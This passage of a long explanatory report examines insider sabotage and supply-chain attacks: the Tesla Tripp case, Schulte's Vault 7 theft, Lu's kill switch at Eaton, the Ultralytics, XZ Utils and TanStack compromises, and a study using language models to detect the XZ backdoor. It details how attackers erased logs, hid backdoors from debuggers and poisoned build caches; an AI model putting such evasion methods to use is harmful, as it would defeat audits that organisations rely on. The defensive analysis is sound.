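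Tesla fired Tripp on 19 June and sued him the next day. In its complaint, Tesla (2018) alleged that he had admitted writing software that "hacked" the manufacturing system and sending several gigabytes of data outside the company. It also alleged that he had put software on three colleagues' computers so that it would keep exporting data after he left and make them look guilty. The complaint repeats the wording of a Nevada law against "modifying" data and programs without permission, but it doesn't describe any change to the code that ran the factory or mention false usernames.

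Tripp said he was a whistleblower. He had become concerned about how much material the factory scrapped, complained to his managers and written to Musk twice. In late May 2018 he contacted reporters, and Business Insider published two articles based partly on what he gave it. *Tesla, Inc. v. Tripp* (U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, 2020) describes how Tesla found him. Investigators checked the manufacturing system's audit logs to see who could have supplied the information in the articles, and identified Tripp as the potential source. He first denied it in interviews and then admitted it.

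The attribution of the leak to Tripp is solid because his admission matches an audit log. Musk's claim that Tripp also changed code is less well supported. Tripp sued Tesla for defamation, arguing that the claim was false. The judge, Miranda Du, noted that Tripp had admitted building his own queries in SQL, a database language, to produce the reports he leaked. But a query that adds up scrapped parts doesn't change the factory's software. Du wrote that Musk's statement was "perhaps not precisely true", but that its gist was true.

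That was enough to defeat the defamation claim, which fails if the overall sting of a statement is true, even if some details are not. Du declined to decide what would count as a "direct code change", since that would have meant examining the email too closely. She similarly treated the word "sabotage" as exaggeration about an employee whose leaks could harm Tesla's reputation. Leaking production figures isn't sabotage in the stricter sense of a deliberate change meant to make a system fail.

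The case ended without a trial. Chiem (2020), in *Ex-Worker To Pay $400K To End Tesla 'Saboteur' Feud*, reports that Tripp agreed to pay Tesla $400,000 and didn't contest its claims that he had broken trade secrets law, Nevada's computer crimes law and his contract. According to the settlement, an investment firm betting against Tesla's shares had funded his counterclaims. The computer crimes law also covers the unauthorised use and disclosure of data, so not contesting that claim isn't the same as admitting that he changed any code.

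The code changes were therefore never proved. Nor did the court rule on the software that Tripp had allegedly put on his colleagues' computers. If the allegation were true, it would show how an insider can mislead an investigation, because three innocent people's names would have appeared in the logs. But Tesla didn't explain in its complaint how it knew that he had put the software there. Du also noted that Tesla had not argued that it lost any revenue, profits, sales or customers because of him, which makes it hard to believe that he seriously disrupted production.

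### The confession at Fremont in 2020

Tesla reported another case in 2020, at its factory in Fremont, California. The company told staff that an employee had sabotaged part of the factory, tried to blame a co-worker and tried to destroy a company computer. Tesla said that he confessed when the company showed him the evidence, and that it fired him.

If Tesla's account is accurate, the confession settles who did it. But the company didn't publish the method or the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which records exposed him or how he tried to incriminate his co-worker. He may have used the co-worker's login or computer, like the telecommunications programmer who planted a logic bomb from his project leader's desk, or he may just have accused them. Destroying the computer would have removed the records stored on it, but not those on the servers it had connected to.

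The description is also too vague to show whether this was sabotage of software, since an employee can stop a production line by changing a setting or by cutting a cable. The case supports little beyond the general point that saboteurs sometimes try to shift the blame.

### Telling sabotage from wear in a robot

None of these cases concerns a drone, a self-driving vehicle or a robot whose control software an insider was shown to have altered. The most recent is from 2020, so they aren't evidence of how often insiders sabotaged such machines in 2025 or 2026. The same methods of investigation would apply, but a robot's movements leave additional evidence and add possible innocent explanations.

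A robot's controller usually handles two kinds of data that an investigator would want. Commands tell each motor what to do, and sensor readings show what the joint did. If an arm was supposed to press with 50 newtons and pressed with 90, comparing the two is a sensible first step. (The cases in this table are invented.)

| What the logs show | Likely explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
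| Command of 50 newtons, reading of 90 | A worn joint or a faulty motor | Altered software that records false commands |
| Command of 50, reading of 50, but a damaged workpiece | A sensor that reads too low | Altered software that reports false readings |
| Command of 90, with the approved software installed | A mistake or sabotage in the approved version or its settings | An operator who chose the wrong program |
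| Command of 90, with no matching entry in the control room's log | A device sending its own commands, as in Maroochy | A gap in the log |

The first two rows are a problem if the same software controls the arm and writes the logs, as with the doubled updates alleged at ByteDance. A separate force gauge or a meter on the arm's power supply would help, because the controller's software can't change their readings.

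Wear is the most common rival explanation, but it usually develops over weeks or months, as gears loosen and sensors drift. A new version of a program takes effect as soon as the robot loads it, so a sudden change in the robot's behavior on the day of an update is suspicious. But technicians often replace parts and update software during the same visit, so the date alone may not show which one caused the change. An insider could also write code that increases the force slightly each day to imitate wear.

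Swapping the software is a better test than looking at dates. Suppose a loose joint would make the arm slip in half of all test runs, whichever version it was running. An engineer does five runs with the old version and five with the new one, in random order. If the arm slips in all five runs with the new version and in none with the old one, the chance that the loose joint alone would produce that result is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The engineer can also install the new version on a second arm. If the fault appears there too, the first arm's joint can't be the cause.

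Even so, the test establishes only that the software causes the fault. As in the robot-dev example, it can't show whether the engineer who changed the software meant harm.

Engineers should copy a faulty robot's logs, settings and installed software before they try to repair it. The obvious response is to reinstall the software and replace the suspect part, and a production manager will want that done quickly. Hunter Watertech's reinstallation in Maroochy was a reasonable attempt at repair, and it happened to provide useful evidence because the settings changed again afterwards. If the saboteur had made one change and stopped, reinstalling everything would have fixed the system and erased the change.

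Updates made on site are the hardest to trace. A technician may install new software on a robot directly from a laptop, bypassing the company's code server and build service, which leaves no commit, review or attestation. The robot may record the update only under a general "service" account, with a time from a clock that nobody has set since installation. Many industrial robots compute a short checksum of their safety settings, which technicians can write down and compare at the next visit. Comparing checksums can reveal that someone changed a force limit, but not who changed it.

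As with Boden, the best record of who made such an update may be on the technician's own laptop, which a saboteur has good reason to wipe. Signed software, personal logins and copies of the update records on a separate server would help, as they do with ordinary code. If the robot has no network connection, someone would have to collect those records by hand, ideally not the technician who does the updates.

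## The CIA and Eaton: shared administrator access in court

In both the CIA and Eaton cases, a software developer had worked on a network that colleagues could also reach, and a jury had to decide whether the surviving records pointed to him. Neither case involved AI or robots, and only the Eaton case involved sabotage. Joshua Schulte stole hacking tools from the CIA and gave them to WikiLeaks. Davis Lu planted code that crashed servers at Eaton, a power management company, and locked out its staff.

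### What the CIA's task force found

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. They came from DevLAN, the network on which the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence developed its software. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) is unusually frank about conditions there. Users shared administrator-level passwords and could reach old data indefinitely, and the network had no effective controls on thumb drives and other removable media. The Center had not put most of its sensitive tools into compartments. DevLAN also lacked user activity monitoring and a robust audit of its servers. (Only a redacted, incomplete copy of the report is public. Senator Ron Wyden obtained it from the Justice Department, according to IOL's *CIA unit that developed hacking tools failed to secure own systems*.)

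DevLAN had nevertheless passed its official certification and complied with every agency requirement. The CIA monitored users on its main office network, but its rules didn't require monitoring on "mission systems", which individual units ran for their own operations. Its regular security reviews of privileged users also didn't cover these systems and left out the developers of the tools.

As a result, the agency didn't notice the theft for about a year, until WikiLeaks announced it. The task force admitted that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known. The task force could only estimate that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in the spring of 2016.

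The task force thought WikiLeaks had everything from Stash, which held source code, and Confluence, which held documents. But it believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder of finished tools, which was better protected. WikiLeaks had published older versions from Stash even though Gold held newer ones that were easier to use. That Gold apparently wasn't taken is some evidence that tighter access helped, though Gold was also several terabytes and so harder to carry out of the building. The task force recommended strict need-to-know access to such tools.

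### Schulte's two trials

Schulte had helped write the tools. According to prosecutors, managers moved him to another branch in March 2016 after a dispute with a colleague, and he then used his administrator rights to regain control of a project he had left. The CIA noticed and took those rights away from him and other developers.

At his first trial, in early 2020, his lawyers argued that the network's security was so poor that many other employees or contractors could have taken the same files. According to The Dissenter's *Jury Finds Former CIA Programmer Guilty Of Leaking CIA Hacking Materials*, the jury convicted him of contempt of court and lying to the FBI, but the trial ended in March without a verdict on the espionage charges. Jurors don't have to explain a deadlock, so it isn't clear how much the shared passwords contributed to it.

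It was a serious argument, because a long list of possible suspects weakens even good evidence. Suppose investigators find traces of a theft on one man's workstation. In this invented example, the chance of finding them there is 0.9 if he did it and 0.001 if some other particular person did. If 6 people could have reached the files, and each was equally likely at the start to be the thief, the probability that he did it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 5 × 0.001), or 99%. With 200 people, it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 199 × 0.001), or 82%. A juror could reasonably refuse to convict at 82%, so prosecutors would need more records.

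Schulte represented himself at the second trial, in 2022. He told jurors that the CIA and FBI had made him a scapegoat, and argued that hundreds of people could have taken the files (Neumeister and Hays, 2022, *Software engineer Joshua Schulte convicted in biggest theft ever of CIA secrets*).

The material that WikiLeaks published matched the state of DevLAN in early March 2016, and the prosecution's experts concluded that it came from a backup made on 3 March. A thief could have copied that backup at any later time, because old backups remained accessible. However, its last-access time, which the storage system records when somebody opens a file, was the evening of 20 April. This time shows only the most recent access, so it couldn't rule out an earlier copy during the 48 days after the backup was made.

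Prosecutors said that Schulte had opened an administrator session on a server before he lost his rights, and that the session still worked that evening. By their account, after other developers had left, he used it to roll a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on the server) back to a snapshot from a few days earlier, when he still had his rights. He copied the backup, returned the machine to its state before the rollback, and deleted log files. Restoring the machine also erased its record of what had happened while it was rolled back, but FBI examiners recovered traces of the commands from his CIA workstation.

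The evidence from Schulte's own computer was a good answer to the argument about shared passwords. Many people might have known a password that opened the server, but the commands left traces on his computer at a time when few colleagues were around to use it.

Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (2020) lists further trial evidence that Schulte had put outside CDs and thumb drives into his workstation and that, in early May 2016, he tried to confirm that a terabyte of data had transferred properly. (It gives the year as 2017, which must be a slip.) According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, he sent the files to WikiLeaks from his home computer and wiped its drives on 5 May 2016, 15 days after the theft. He used Tails, an operating system that leaves almost no trace on the computer,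 and Tor, which hides who is communicating with whom. This made the transfer harder to prove than the copying, and emptywheel's *Joshua Schulte Found Guilty on All Counts* (2022) called the espionage charges "far more circumstantial" than the hacking ones.

After nearly three days, the jury convicted him on all nine counts. myMotherLode reports that the judge, Jesse Furman, later found "more than sufficient" evidence for the espionage and hacking convictions. In 2024 Furman sentenced him to 40 years in prison, including more than six for unrelated child pornography crimes, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The sentence also covers intentionally damaging a computer, a charge prosecutors based on the rollback and the deleted logs. Lu was convicted of the same offence, so an insider who tampers with the evidence of a theft may face a charge usually applied to sabotage.

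Between the two trials, the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people don't exceed their authorised access under the main federal hacking law merely by misusing information they are entitled to see. emptywheel expected Schulte to use the ruling in an appeal. In cases like his, a dated record of permissions can matter as much as a record of commands, because it shows what the person was still allowed to do at the time.

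### Lu's kill switch at Eaton

Lu joined Eaton as a software developer in 2007. In 2018 a reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and system access. According to the indictment, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*, the production servers crashed on about 4 August 2019. The company investigated and found unauthorised code that had put a server into an infinite loop. The code kept starting new Java threads (tasks that a program runs side by side) without ending them, until the server crashed or froze.

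A loop like this could have been an accident, because programmers sometimes forget to end threads. But there was also code that deleted colleagues' profile files, and a "kill switch" that nobody could have written by mistake. The switch would lock out everyone else if the company disabled Lu's account in Active Directory, the Microsoft system many companies use to manage staff accounts. It was named IsDLEnabledinAD, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

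Eaton disabled his account on 9 September 2019, and thousands of users around the world were affected. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* dates his dismissal to that day. The department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* reports instead that Eaton placed him on leave and asked for his laptop. The second version is probably right, since both documents have him employed until October.

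Eaton's engineers could have found the switch in advance with a test like the one at Omega, by disabling Lu's account on an isolated copy of their system. Bhalekar (2025), in *The Kill Switch of Vengeance*, recommends scanning for scripts that depend on a date or an account's status, especially when an employee leaves. That search would have been fairly easy here, because the code's name included Lu's initials.

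### Who could reach the Kentucky server

Engineers traced the loop to a computer using Lu's user ID and to a development server in Kentucky. Press reports differ on whether anyone else could use that server. ITPro's *'Insiders don't need to break in'* reports that only Lu "and other developers" had access. Cluley's (2025) *Man found guilty of planting infinite loop logic bomb on ex-employer's system* and PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'* report that only Lu did. The code's location comes close to identifying Lu only if he alone had access, because another developer who could log in might have put it there.

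The Justice Department's announcements don't settle the question. ITPro's version is easier to believe, because a company server normally has administrators as well as users, and someone other than Lu must have had access to find the code. It is also the safer assumption, because it gives less weight to the code's location. The case against Lu was strong even if other developers could use the server.

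The user ID pointed to Lu's account, but a colleague who knew his password could have used it. The kill switch's name also pointed to Lu, but so obviously that someone trying to frame him might have chosen it.

The evidence from Lu's own computer was harder to explain innocently. He had searched the internet for ways to escalate privileges (gain more rights on a system), hide running processes and delete files quickly, though a developer might look up any of these for ordinary work. On the day he had to hand in his laptop, he also deleted encrypted data and ran a command that made it unrecoverable. The deletion doesn't prove what the data was, since people also remove private files before returning a computer, but together with the searches it made an innocent mistake much less likely.

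Lu also made a statement to federal investigators on 7 October 2019. Cluley writes that he admitted he was responsible, while ITPro reports more narrowly that he admitted creating the code that caused the infinite loops. He still pleaded not guilty. If ITPro is right, the plea is consistent with the admission, because the charge required intent and a programmer can write a harmful loop by mistake. That admission also doesn't cover the kill switch. But according to PC Gamer, investigators found the switch on the same server as the loop, so a colleague who wanted to frame Lu would have had to leave it, under his initials, beside malicious code that Lu had written himself.

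A Cleveland jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers. On 21 August 2025, Judge Pamela Barker sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, and left the amount of restitution to be decided later. His lawyers said after the verdict that they planned to appeal, but no ruling on an appeal appears to be public.

Prosecutors put Eaton's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The indictment alleged only a loss of at least $5,000 and damage to ten or more computers. Those figures are legal thresholds, not an early estimate of the harm.

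### Repairing shared access

Engineers often need to share an administrator role, but they can do so without sharing a password. Five practices let an organisation keep the role while recording who used it.

| Practice | Gap it would have closed at the CIA | Gap it would have closed at Eaton |
|---|---|---|
| Named login before taking the administrator role | Shared passwords that hid who was acting | Little, since the code ran under Lu's own user ID |
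| Credentials checked out for each session | Passwords that many people knew at once | Doubt about which developers were using the Kentucky server |
| Session recording | The uncertainty about how much the thief copied | Doubt about who installed the code |
| Emergency accounts that raise an alarm | The year in which nobody noticed the theft | The lack of a way in after the lockout |
| Log copies that administrators can't alter | The deleted server logs | The loss of records from Lu's laptop |

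**Named login** is the simplest of these, and NIST asks for it where organisations keep shared accounts. On Linux, an engineer logs in under her own name and uses a tool called sudo to run a command as the administrator. The log records both her name and the command. But if she uses sudo to open an administrator's command line, the log may show only that she opened it, so organisations usually need to restrict that option or record the session as well. They also have to block direct logins to the administrator account, or people will keep using the old password.

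With **credential check-out**, a program called a vault stores the administrator password, and engineers don't know it until they need it. An engineer logs in to the vault under her own name, gives a reason, and receives the password for, say, an hour. The vault then changes it. If the vault gives the password to only one person at a time, an investigator doesn't have to choose between three engineers who were logged in together. The automatic change also stops former staff from using an old password they remember.

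Changing a password doesn't normally end a session that is already open, and prosecutors said Schulte relied on such a session after losing his administrator rights. The vault therefore has to close the session when the hour ends. Administrators should also check the server for extra login keys, since anyone with full control of a machine can add a key that works without the password.

**Session recording**, usually done at the gateway where engineers log in, saves the commands they type and the server's replies, or a video of the screen. On DevLAN, a recording might have shown which backup Schulte opened and how much of it he copied. At Eaton, it could have shown Lu installing the kill switch, but not the switch firing weeks later, because the code ran without anyone logged in. When an engineer runs a script, the recording may show only its name, such as "cleanup", so the system should save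 a copy of the script too.

Recordings also need protection, because they can include passwords, source code and classified documents. An agency that let every administrator watch them would weaken its own compartments.

Emergency accounts are for when the vault or the staff directory isn't working. Nobody uses them day to day, their passwords stay sealed, and any login immediately alerts people who don't hold the password. At Eaton, such an account would have helped only if it existed outside Active Directory and the systems the kill switch could reach. Even then, it would have shortened the lockout but not prevented it.

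At the CIA, the benefit would have come from the alarm. If developers used a shared administrator password every day, an alarm on each use would go off so often that people would ignore it. Once ordinary work goes through named logins and the vault, direct administrator sessions are rare enough to investigate. An alarm on the evening of 20 April 2016 might have led the CIA to Schulte before he wiped his drives on 5 May.

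**Protected logs** matter most when the suspect is an administrator. The server sends each log entry within seconds to a second machine, where the server's administrators have no account and nothing can be deleted until a set date. Rolling back a virtual machine, as Schulte did, doesn't affect entries already sent. An administrator may be able to stop the server from sending new entries, but the sudden gap is suspicious and can trigger an alarm. At Eaton, copies of the laptop's logs could have preserved the commands Lu ran before he returned the laptop, though not the encrypted data he deleted.

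The people who run the second machine must not be the people it is meant to monitor. Cluley mentions Nickolas Sharp, an engineer at the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, who posed as an anonymous hacker and tried to extort $2 million from the company. Ubiquiti put him on the team investigating the breach. Prosecutors said he had also cut the retention period for some of the company's logs to one day.

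## Ultralytics and XZ Utils: malicious releases from trusted accounts

Schulte and Lu were employees, so investigators knew whose computers to examine. Open-source projects often know a contributor only by a user name, yet many companies install whatever that contributor releases. In early 2024, a maintainer of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, released two versions with a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that ran them. The maintainer had earned the project's trust over about two years. That December, an outsider took over the release process of Ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision package, and used that insider's position to release four malicious versions.

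### The four malicious versions of Ultralytics

Python developers download packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI). A project can upload a release with an API token, which is a long-lived credential. It can also use Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from one named build workflow with a short-lived credential. The workflow can then attach an attestation. Ultralytics used Trusted Publishing but had left a working API token in place, possibly from before it switched.

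PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes two rounds of malicious releases but does not specify which versions belonged to each. The account below combines that description with the dates in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

| Version | Published in December 2024 (UTC) | Route to PyPI | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | The project's automated build | Yes |
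| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | The project's automated build | Yes |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | Direct upload with a stolen token | None |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December | Direct upload with a stolen token | None |

Version 8.3.41 stayed online for about 12 hours. Three and a half hours after it was removed, the still-compromised build produced another malicious version.

The malicious code mined cryptocurrency on victims' machines (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024, *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*). A miner is fairly easy to notice because it keeps the processor busy. The attacker could have used the same access to change how the package recognises objects in an image, and users would probably have taken much longer to notice that.

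### A valid origin and a safe artefact

While the attack was still going on, the attestations showed investigators that the project's own workflow had published versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, so a stolen token couldn't explain those two versions. Either the malicious code was in the source repository or it had entered during the build. Investigators later found that the attacker had tampered with the build cache, a store of files that the build reuses to save time.

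The versions of 7 December had no attestations and corresponded to nothing in the source repository. PyPI staff could therefore tell that the attacker was using a token and no longer needed the build. Without this difference, a team might have spent the day searching the build for a fault unrelated to the new releases.

The attestations for version 8.3.41 were accurate, so they gave no sign that the release was malicious. The expected workflow had built the package from the expected repository, and the signature covered the hash of the finished file, which included the miner. A valid origin means that the expected process made an artefact. Whether the artefact is safe depends on what went into that process and what the finished program does. Checking this requires examining the program, or rebuilding it on a clean machine and comparing the results.

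Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, wrote that the attack appeared to have "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Socket, a software security company, reports that William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build the attestation system, rejected this and pointed to the valid attestations. PyPI also said the attacker had not exploited a security flaw in PyPI. Woodruff is right about the first two versions, since the signing worked as designed. Jocher's description fits the last two a little better, because uploading with a token avoids attestations, but PyPI permits both routes.

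PyPI expects such uploads to become less effective once installation tools record where a package normally comes from. If every user's software had rejected Ultralytics releases without an attestation, it would have blocked two of the four malicious versions.

The attestations also didn't identify the attacker. The commit that triggered the first malicious release carried the name of the project's bot account, UltralyticsAssistant. An outsider who controlled the account would leave the same record as an employee who could use it, though a company that found such a commit in its own repository would naturally start by questioning those employees.

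### How Jia Tan became a maintainer of XZ Utils

For years XZ Utils depended on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates the campaign against the project to late 2021, when an account under the name Jia Tan appeared. Tan sent small, useful patches and eventually became co-maintainer. As The Intercept (2024) notes, Tan could then add code without anyone's approval.

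*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Tan across several projects and dates the first release under Tan's control to March 2023. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) puts Tan's first release in December 2022. Either way, Tan had been making releases for about a year before the malicious one.

Other accounts may have helped Tan. After Tan submitted a patch in 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar, who was new to the mailing list, joined the discussion almost at once, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024). sec.today's *Social engineering for open-source supply chain attack profit* adds a third name, Dennis Ens, and treats all three as invented people who pressed Collin to hand over the project. The timing is suspicious, but users do complain about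 slow-moving free software, and nobody has publicly shown who ran those accounts.

In 2021 Tan's account replaced a function in another project, libarchive, with a less secure one, and no one noticed. In July 2023 Tan turned off a feature in the XZ builds that OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service, was checking. The backdoor later relied on that feature. A reviewer who saw either change alone could reasonably have taken it for carelessness or routine maintenance.

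### The file that was only in the release archive

The XZ source code is in a public Git repository, but Linux distributions generally built the program from a release archive, a compressed file of source code that a maintainer uploads with each version. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) explains that an XZ release came with archives that GitHub generated from the repository and four more that a maintainer uploaded by hand, along with signatures.

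Tan split the backdoor between the repository and the hand-made archives. The repository contained most of the malicious code, disguised as compressed test files. The archives also contained a build file called build-to-host.m4, which extracted the hidden code and added it to the finished library. Tan had set the repository to ignore this file, so someone reading the repository could see the test files but not the build file that used them.

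Maintainers often add generated build scripts to an archive so that users don't need the tools that generate them. A difference between the archive and the repository was therefore not suspicious by itself. Comparing the two would have produced a list of extra files, nearly all harmless, and a tired reviewer might well have skipped the malicious one, build-to-host.m4. But that file was an altered copy of one from another project, so comparing it with the original would have revealed the added line.

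The signatures couldn't help, because the maintainer whom users trusted to make releases had made this one. A stricter provenance check would have helped. If distributions had accepted only archives with an attestation that a build service had generated them from a named commit, they would have rejected Tan's hand-made archive. Tan would then have had to commit the build file to the repository or change the build service's instructions, and other people could have read either change.

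They might still have missed it. The disguised test files were public for about five weeks before anyone exposed them, even though no test in version 5.6.0 used them. After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI advised projects not to let contributors commit files that people can't read, citing XZ. A compression tool needs some compressed test data, but a project can ask for a short, readable program that generates it.

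A reproducible build would have helped only if the people repeating it had started from the repository. If they had all built from Tan's archive, their results would have matched and all contained the backdoor, as with Thompson's corrupted compiler.

### How slow logins exposed the backdoor

Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed over several weeks that remote logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using a lot of processor time. A memory-checking tool also reported errors in the XZ library. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) compares two failed logins through SSH, the program administrators use to reach other machines. The attempt took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it.

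SSH doesn't use XZ directly, but several distributions had modified it in a way that loaded the XZ library. Each time the login program started, the backdoor searched memory for the functions it was built to replace, which caused the half-second delay. Freund found that the malicious code ran during logins that use a cryptographic key. He thought it probably let an attacker get in without authorisation, though he hadn't yet worked out exactly how.

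The backdoor was built to avoid attention. It stayed inactive under some debugging tools, and the delay disappeared when Freund started the login service by hand in the ordinary way. It also entered the library only when someone built a Debian or RPM package (the two main Linux package formats), so a developer who compiled the same archive for a quick test would have got a clean program. When the memory errors appeared, Tan released version 5.6.1 with changes that worked around them.

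Freund published his findings on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0. By then, it had reached mostly test versions of Linux distributions. He had worked backwards from a symptom to the library and then to the archive. If the backdoor had searched memory faster, it could have reached the stable versions that companies run on their servers.

*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could detect the XZ backdoor. The models summarised the differences between compiled copies of XZ Utils 5.6.0 and an earlier version, then judged from the summaries whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 judged the changes malicious whether it read its own summaries or those of the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini judged them malicious from GPT-5's summaries but harmless from its own. This kind of check would work even on a correctly signed release.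 However, the XZ backdoor was famous by 2025, so the models may have learned about it in training, and one known attack is weak evidence of how they would do with a new one.

### Why two years of commits don't identify Jia Tan

Investigators usually find it easier to name a suspect than to show intent, but the reverse is true of XZ. The malicious code was deliberately disguised as test data, and its build file was deliberately kept out of the repository. Tan's real identity has never been publicly established.

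Freund thought it more likely that the maintainer was directly involved than that somebody had stolen their credentials, because the committer had been active for weeks and had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. That is a good argument that whoever normally used the account was responsible, but it doesn't show whether one person or several used it.

A team could have produced Tan's consistent patches by agreeing on a style and working hours, or by having one member edit everything before it went out. If a single author and a small team were equally likely to produce each patch in Tan's usual manner, even 500 such patches wouldn't change the odds between the two explanations. Tan's signatures on the releases also don't show whether Tan was one person, because a team can share a signing key, as with robot-dev.

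People have also searched the commit times for clues. A commit's time zone might suggest where its author lived, but it is as easy to fake as the author's name. *Re: Analysis on who is Jia Tan* (Bachmeyer, 2024) is a reply to Alejandro Colomar, who had been trying to work out from the repository who Tan was and who Tan might work for, and who had just admitted that Bachmeyer's script had exposed a mistake in his timestamp analysis. Even a correct analysis would show only when the committer wanted to appear to be working.

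One person may also have used several names. *Wolves in the Repository* notes that a little-used account, created after 2021, contributed a feature that may have been part of the attack and contributed nothing after the discovery. The feature could have been a genuine contribution. GitHub's login records might show whether this account and Tan's were ever used from the same IP address, though a careful attacker would have hidden it.

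### Malicious packages with valid attestations in 2026

In 2026 attackers repeated the Ultralytics pattern on a larger scale. On 11 May somebody published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web-development tools distributed through npm, the main JavaScript package registry. The attack took six minutes. The malware stole passwords and keys from developers' machines and used them to infect other packages. According to Security Boulevard (2026), it had reached more than 170 packages by the end of the day, including some from the AI companies Mistral AI and Guardrails AI.

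Ultralytics 8.3.41, a malicious package, had a valid attestation 17 months before this worm, which Security Boulevard calls the first documented worm to spread through packages with valid, signed provenance. That may still be true of worms, which, unlike malicious packages in general, copy themselves from one victim to the next.

The attacker published the malicious packages without stealing an npm token. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) explains that code from an outsider's proposed change contaminated the project's build cache. When the maintainers later merged unrelated changes, the release build loaded the contaminated files, and code in them used the build's own permission to publish. Debian's *CVE-2026-45321* records that nobody had modified the publishing workflow. An ordinary review of the source code and the workflow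 would therefore have found nothing wrong.

Here too, the author name didn't identify the attacker. The attacker had put the name "claude" and an invented email address on the malicious commit, according to a copy of TanStack's account in traeai's *Postmortem*. A reader might have mistaken the commit for the work of Anthropic's AI model.

Several reports said the packages had valid attestations at SLSA Build 3. SLSA (2026) replied that the attestations were valid and correctly identified the repository, the workflow and the build platform. SLSA added, however, that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build 2. TanStack's builds lacked the isolation that Build 3 requires, so one build could contaminate another's cache, and code running in a build could access that build's signing credentials.

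The SLSA project argues that a Build 3 platform would have prevented this attack. That is very likely right, since the attacker depended on the shared cache, but it is also partly true by definition, because a platform on which such an attack works doesn't meet Build 3. A valid signature doesn't show how well a platform isolates its builds, so users have to check that separately, and the journalists who reported the wrong level evidently did not. Build 3 also requires projects to trust more people. On GitHub, projects currently reach it by using a shared workflow, which makes whoever controls that workflow an insider for all of them.

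According to SLSA, users who checked the attestations and accepted only packages from the expected builder would still have accepted the malicious ones. SLSA's source levels would probably not have stopped them either, because the commits that triggered the release were legitimate. An independent rebuild could have revealed the tampering, because it wouldn't have used the contaminated cache.

The clearest warning was in another record, which showed that both builds that published the packages had failed. A failed build shouldn't publish anything. SLSA says that an alert for this would have caught the attack within minutes, but standard tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the build succeeded. Outside researchers noticed the packages in about 20 minutes. TanStack acknowledged that discovery might have taken far longer if the malware hadn't broken the project's tests, so a more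 careful attacker would have avoided both the alert and the early discovery.

The damage continued at companies that had installed the packages, including Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. But Grafana reports that the security firm Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in the code delivered to Grafana's users.

### What the registries changed

GitHub, which runs npm, had already announced a plan for staged publishing in *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025). With staged publishing, a build uploads a release to a waiting area, and a maintainer must approve it with a second login factor before anyone can install it. The Hacker News (2026) reported the feature's general release in May 2026. It is optional, and GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends that projects limit their automated builds to staging.

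The security researcher Adnan Khan wanted every npm publisher to turn it on that day, while a commenter called it a "band aid" (both quoted in InfoQ, 2026).

In June, GitHub also stopped builds that handle untrusted code from changing the cache that other builds share. This blocks the particular route used against TanStack and protects projects even if their maintainers have never considered the risk from caches.

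The registries now also check package content more closely. Since July 2026, npm has scanned new packages for malware before anyone can install them, which typically takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but points out that GitHub's existing technology leaves hundreds of malicious packages online each day, and doubts that running it earlier will make it much more effective. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says that maintainers can now approve a staged package only after the scan has finished.

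In PyPI's main case of 2026, attackers used stolen tokens to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models, and of another package, telnyx. Both projects adopted Trusted Publishing only afterwards, so their releases did not usually carry attestations, and a missing one could not have warned users. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes. At its normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, LiteLLM would have had about 258,000 in that time, so roughly 46% of installations took whatever version was newest.

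For this reason PyPI recommends waiting, for example for three days, before installing a new release. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to projects, has waited three days by default since July 2026, except for security fixes. PyPI also stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old, so that an attacker with a stolen token can't add malware to an old version that people trust. Willison quotes PyPI's Seth Larson as saying that, as far as PyPI knew, nobody had tried this yet.

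The table applies three of these controls to the main cases, as if each had been compulsory at the time.

| Malicious release | Attestation from the usual build required | Maintainer approves each release | Users wait three days |
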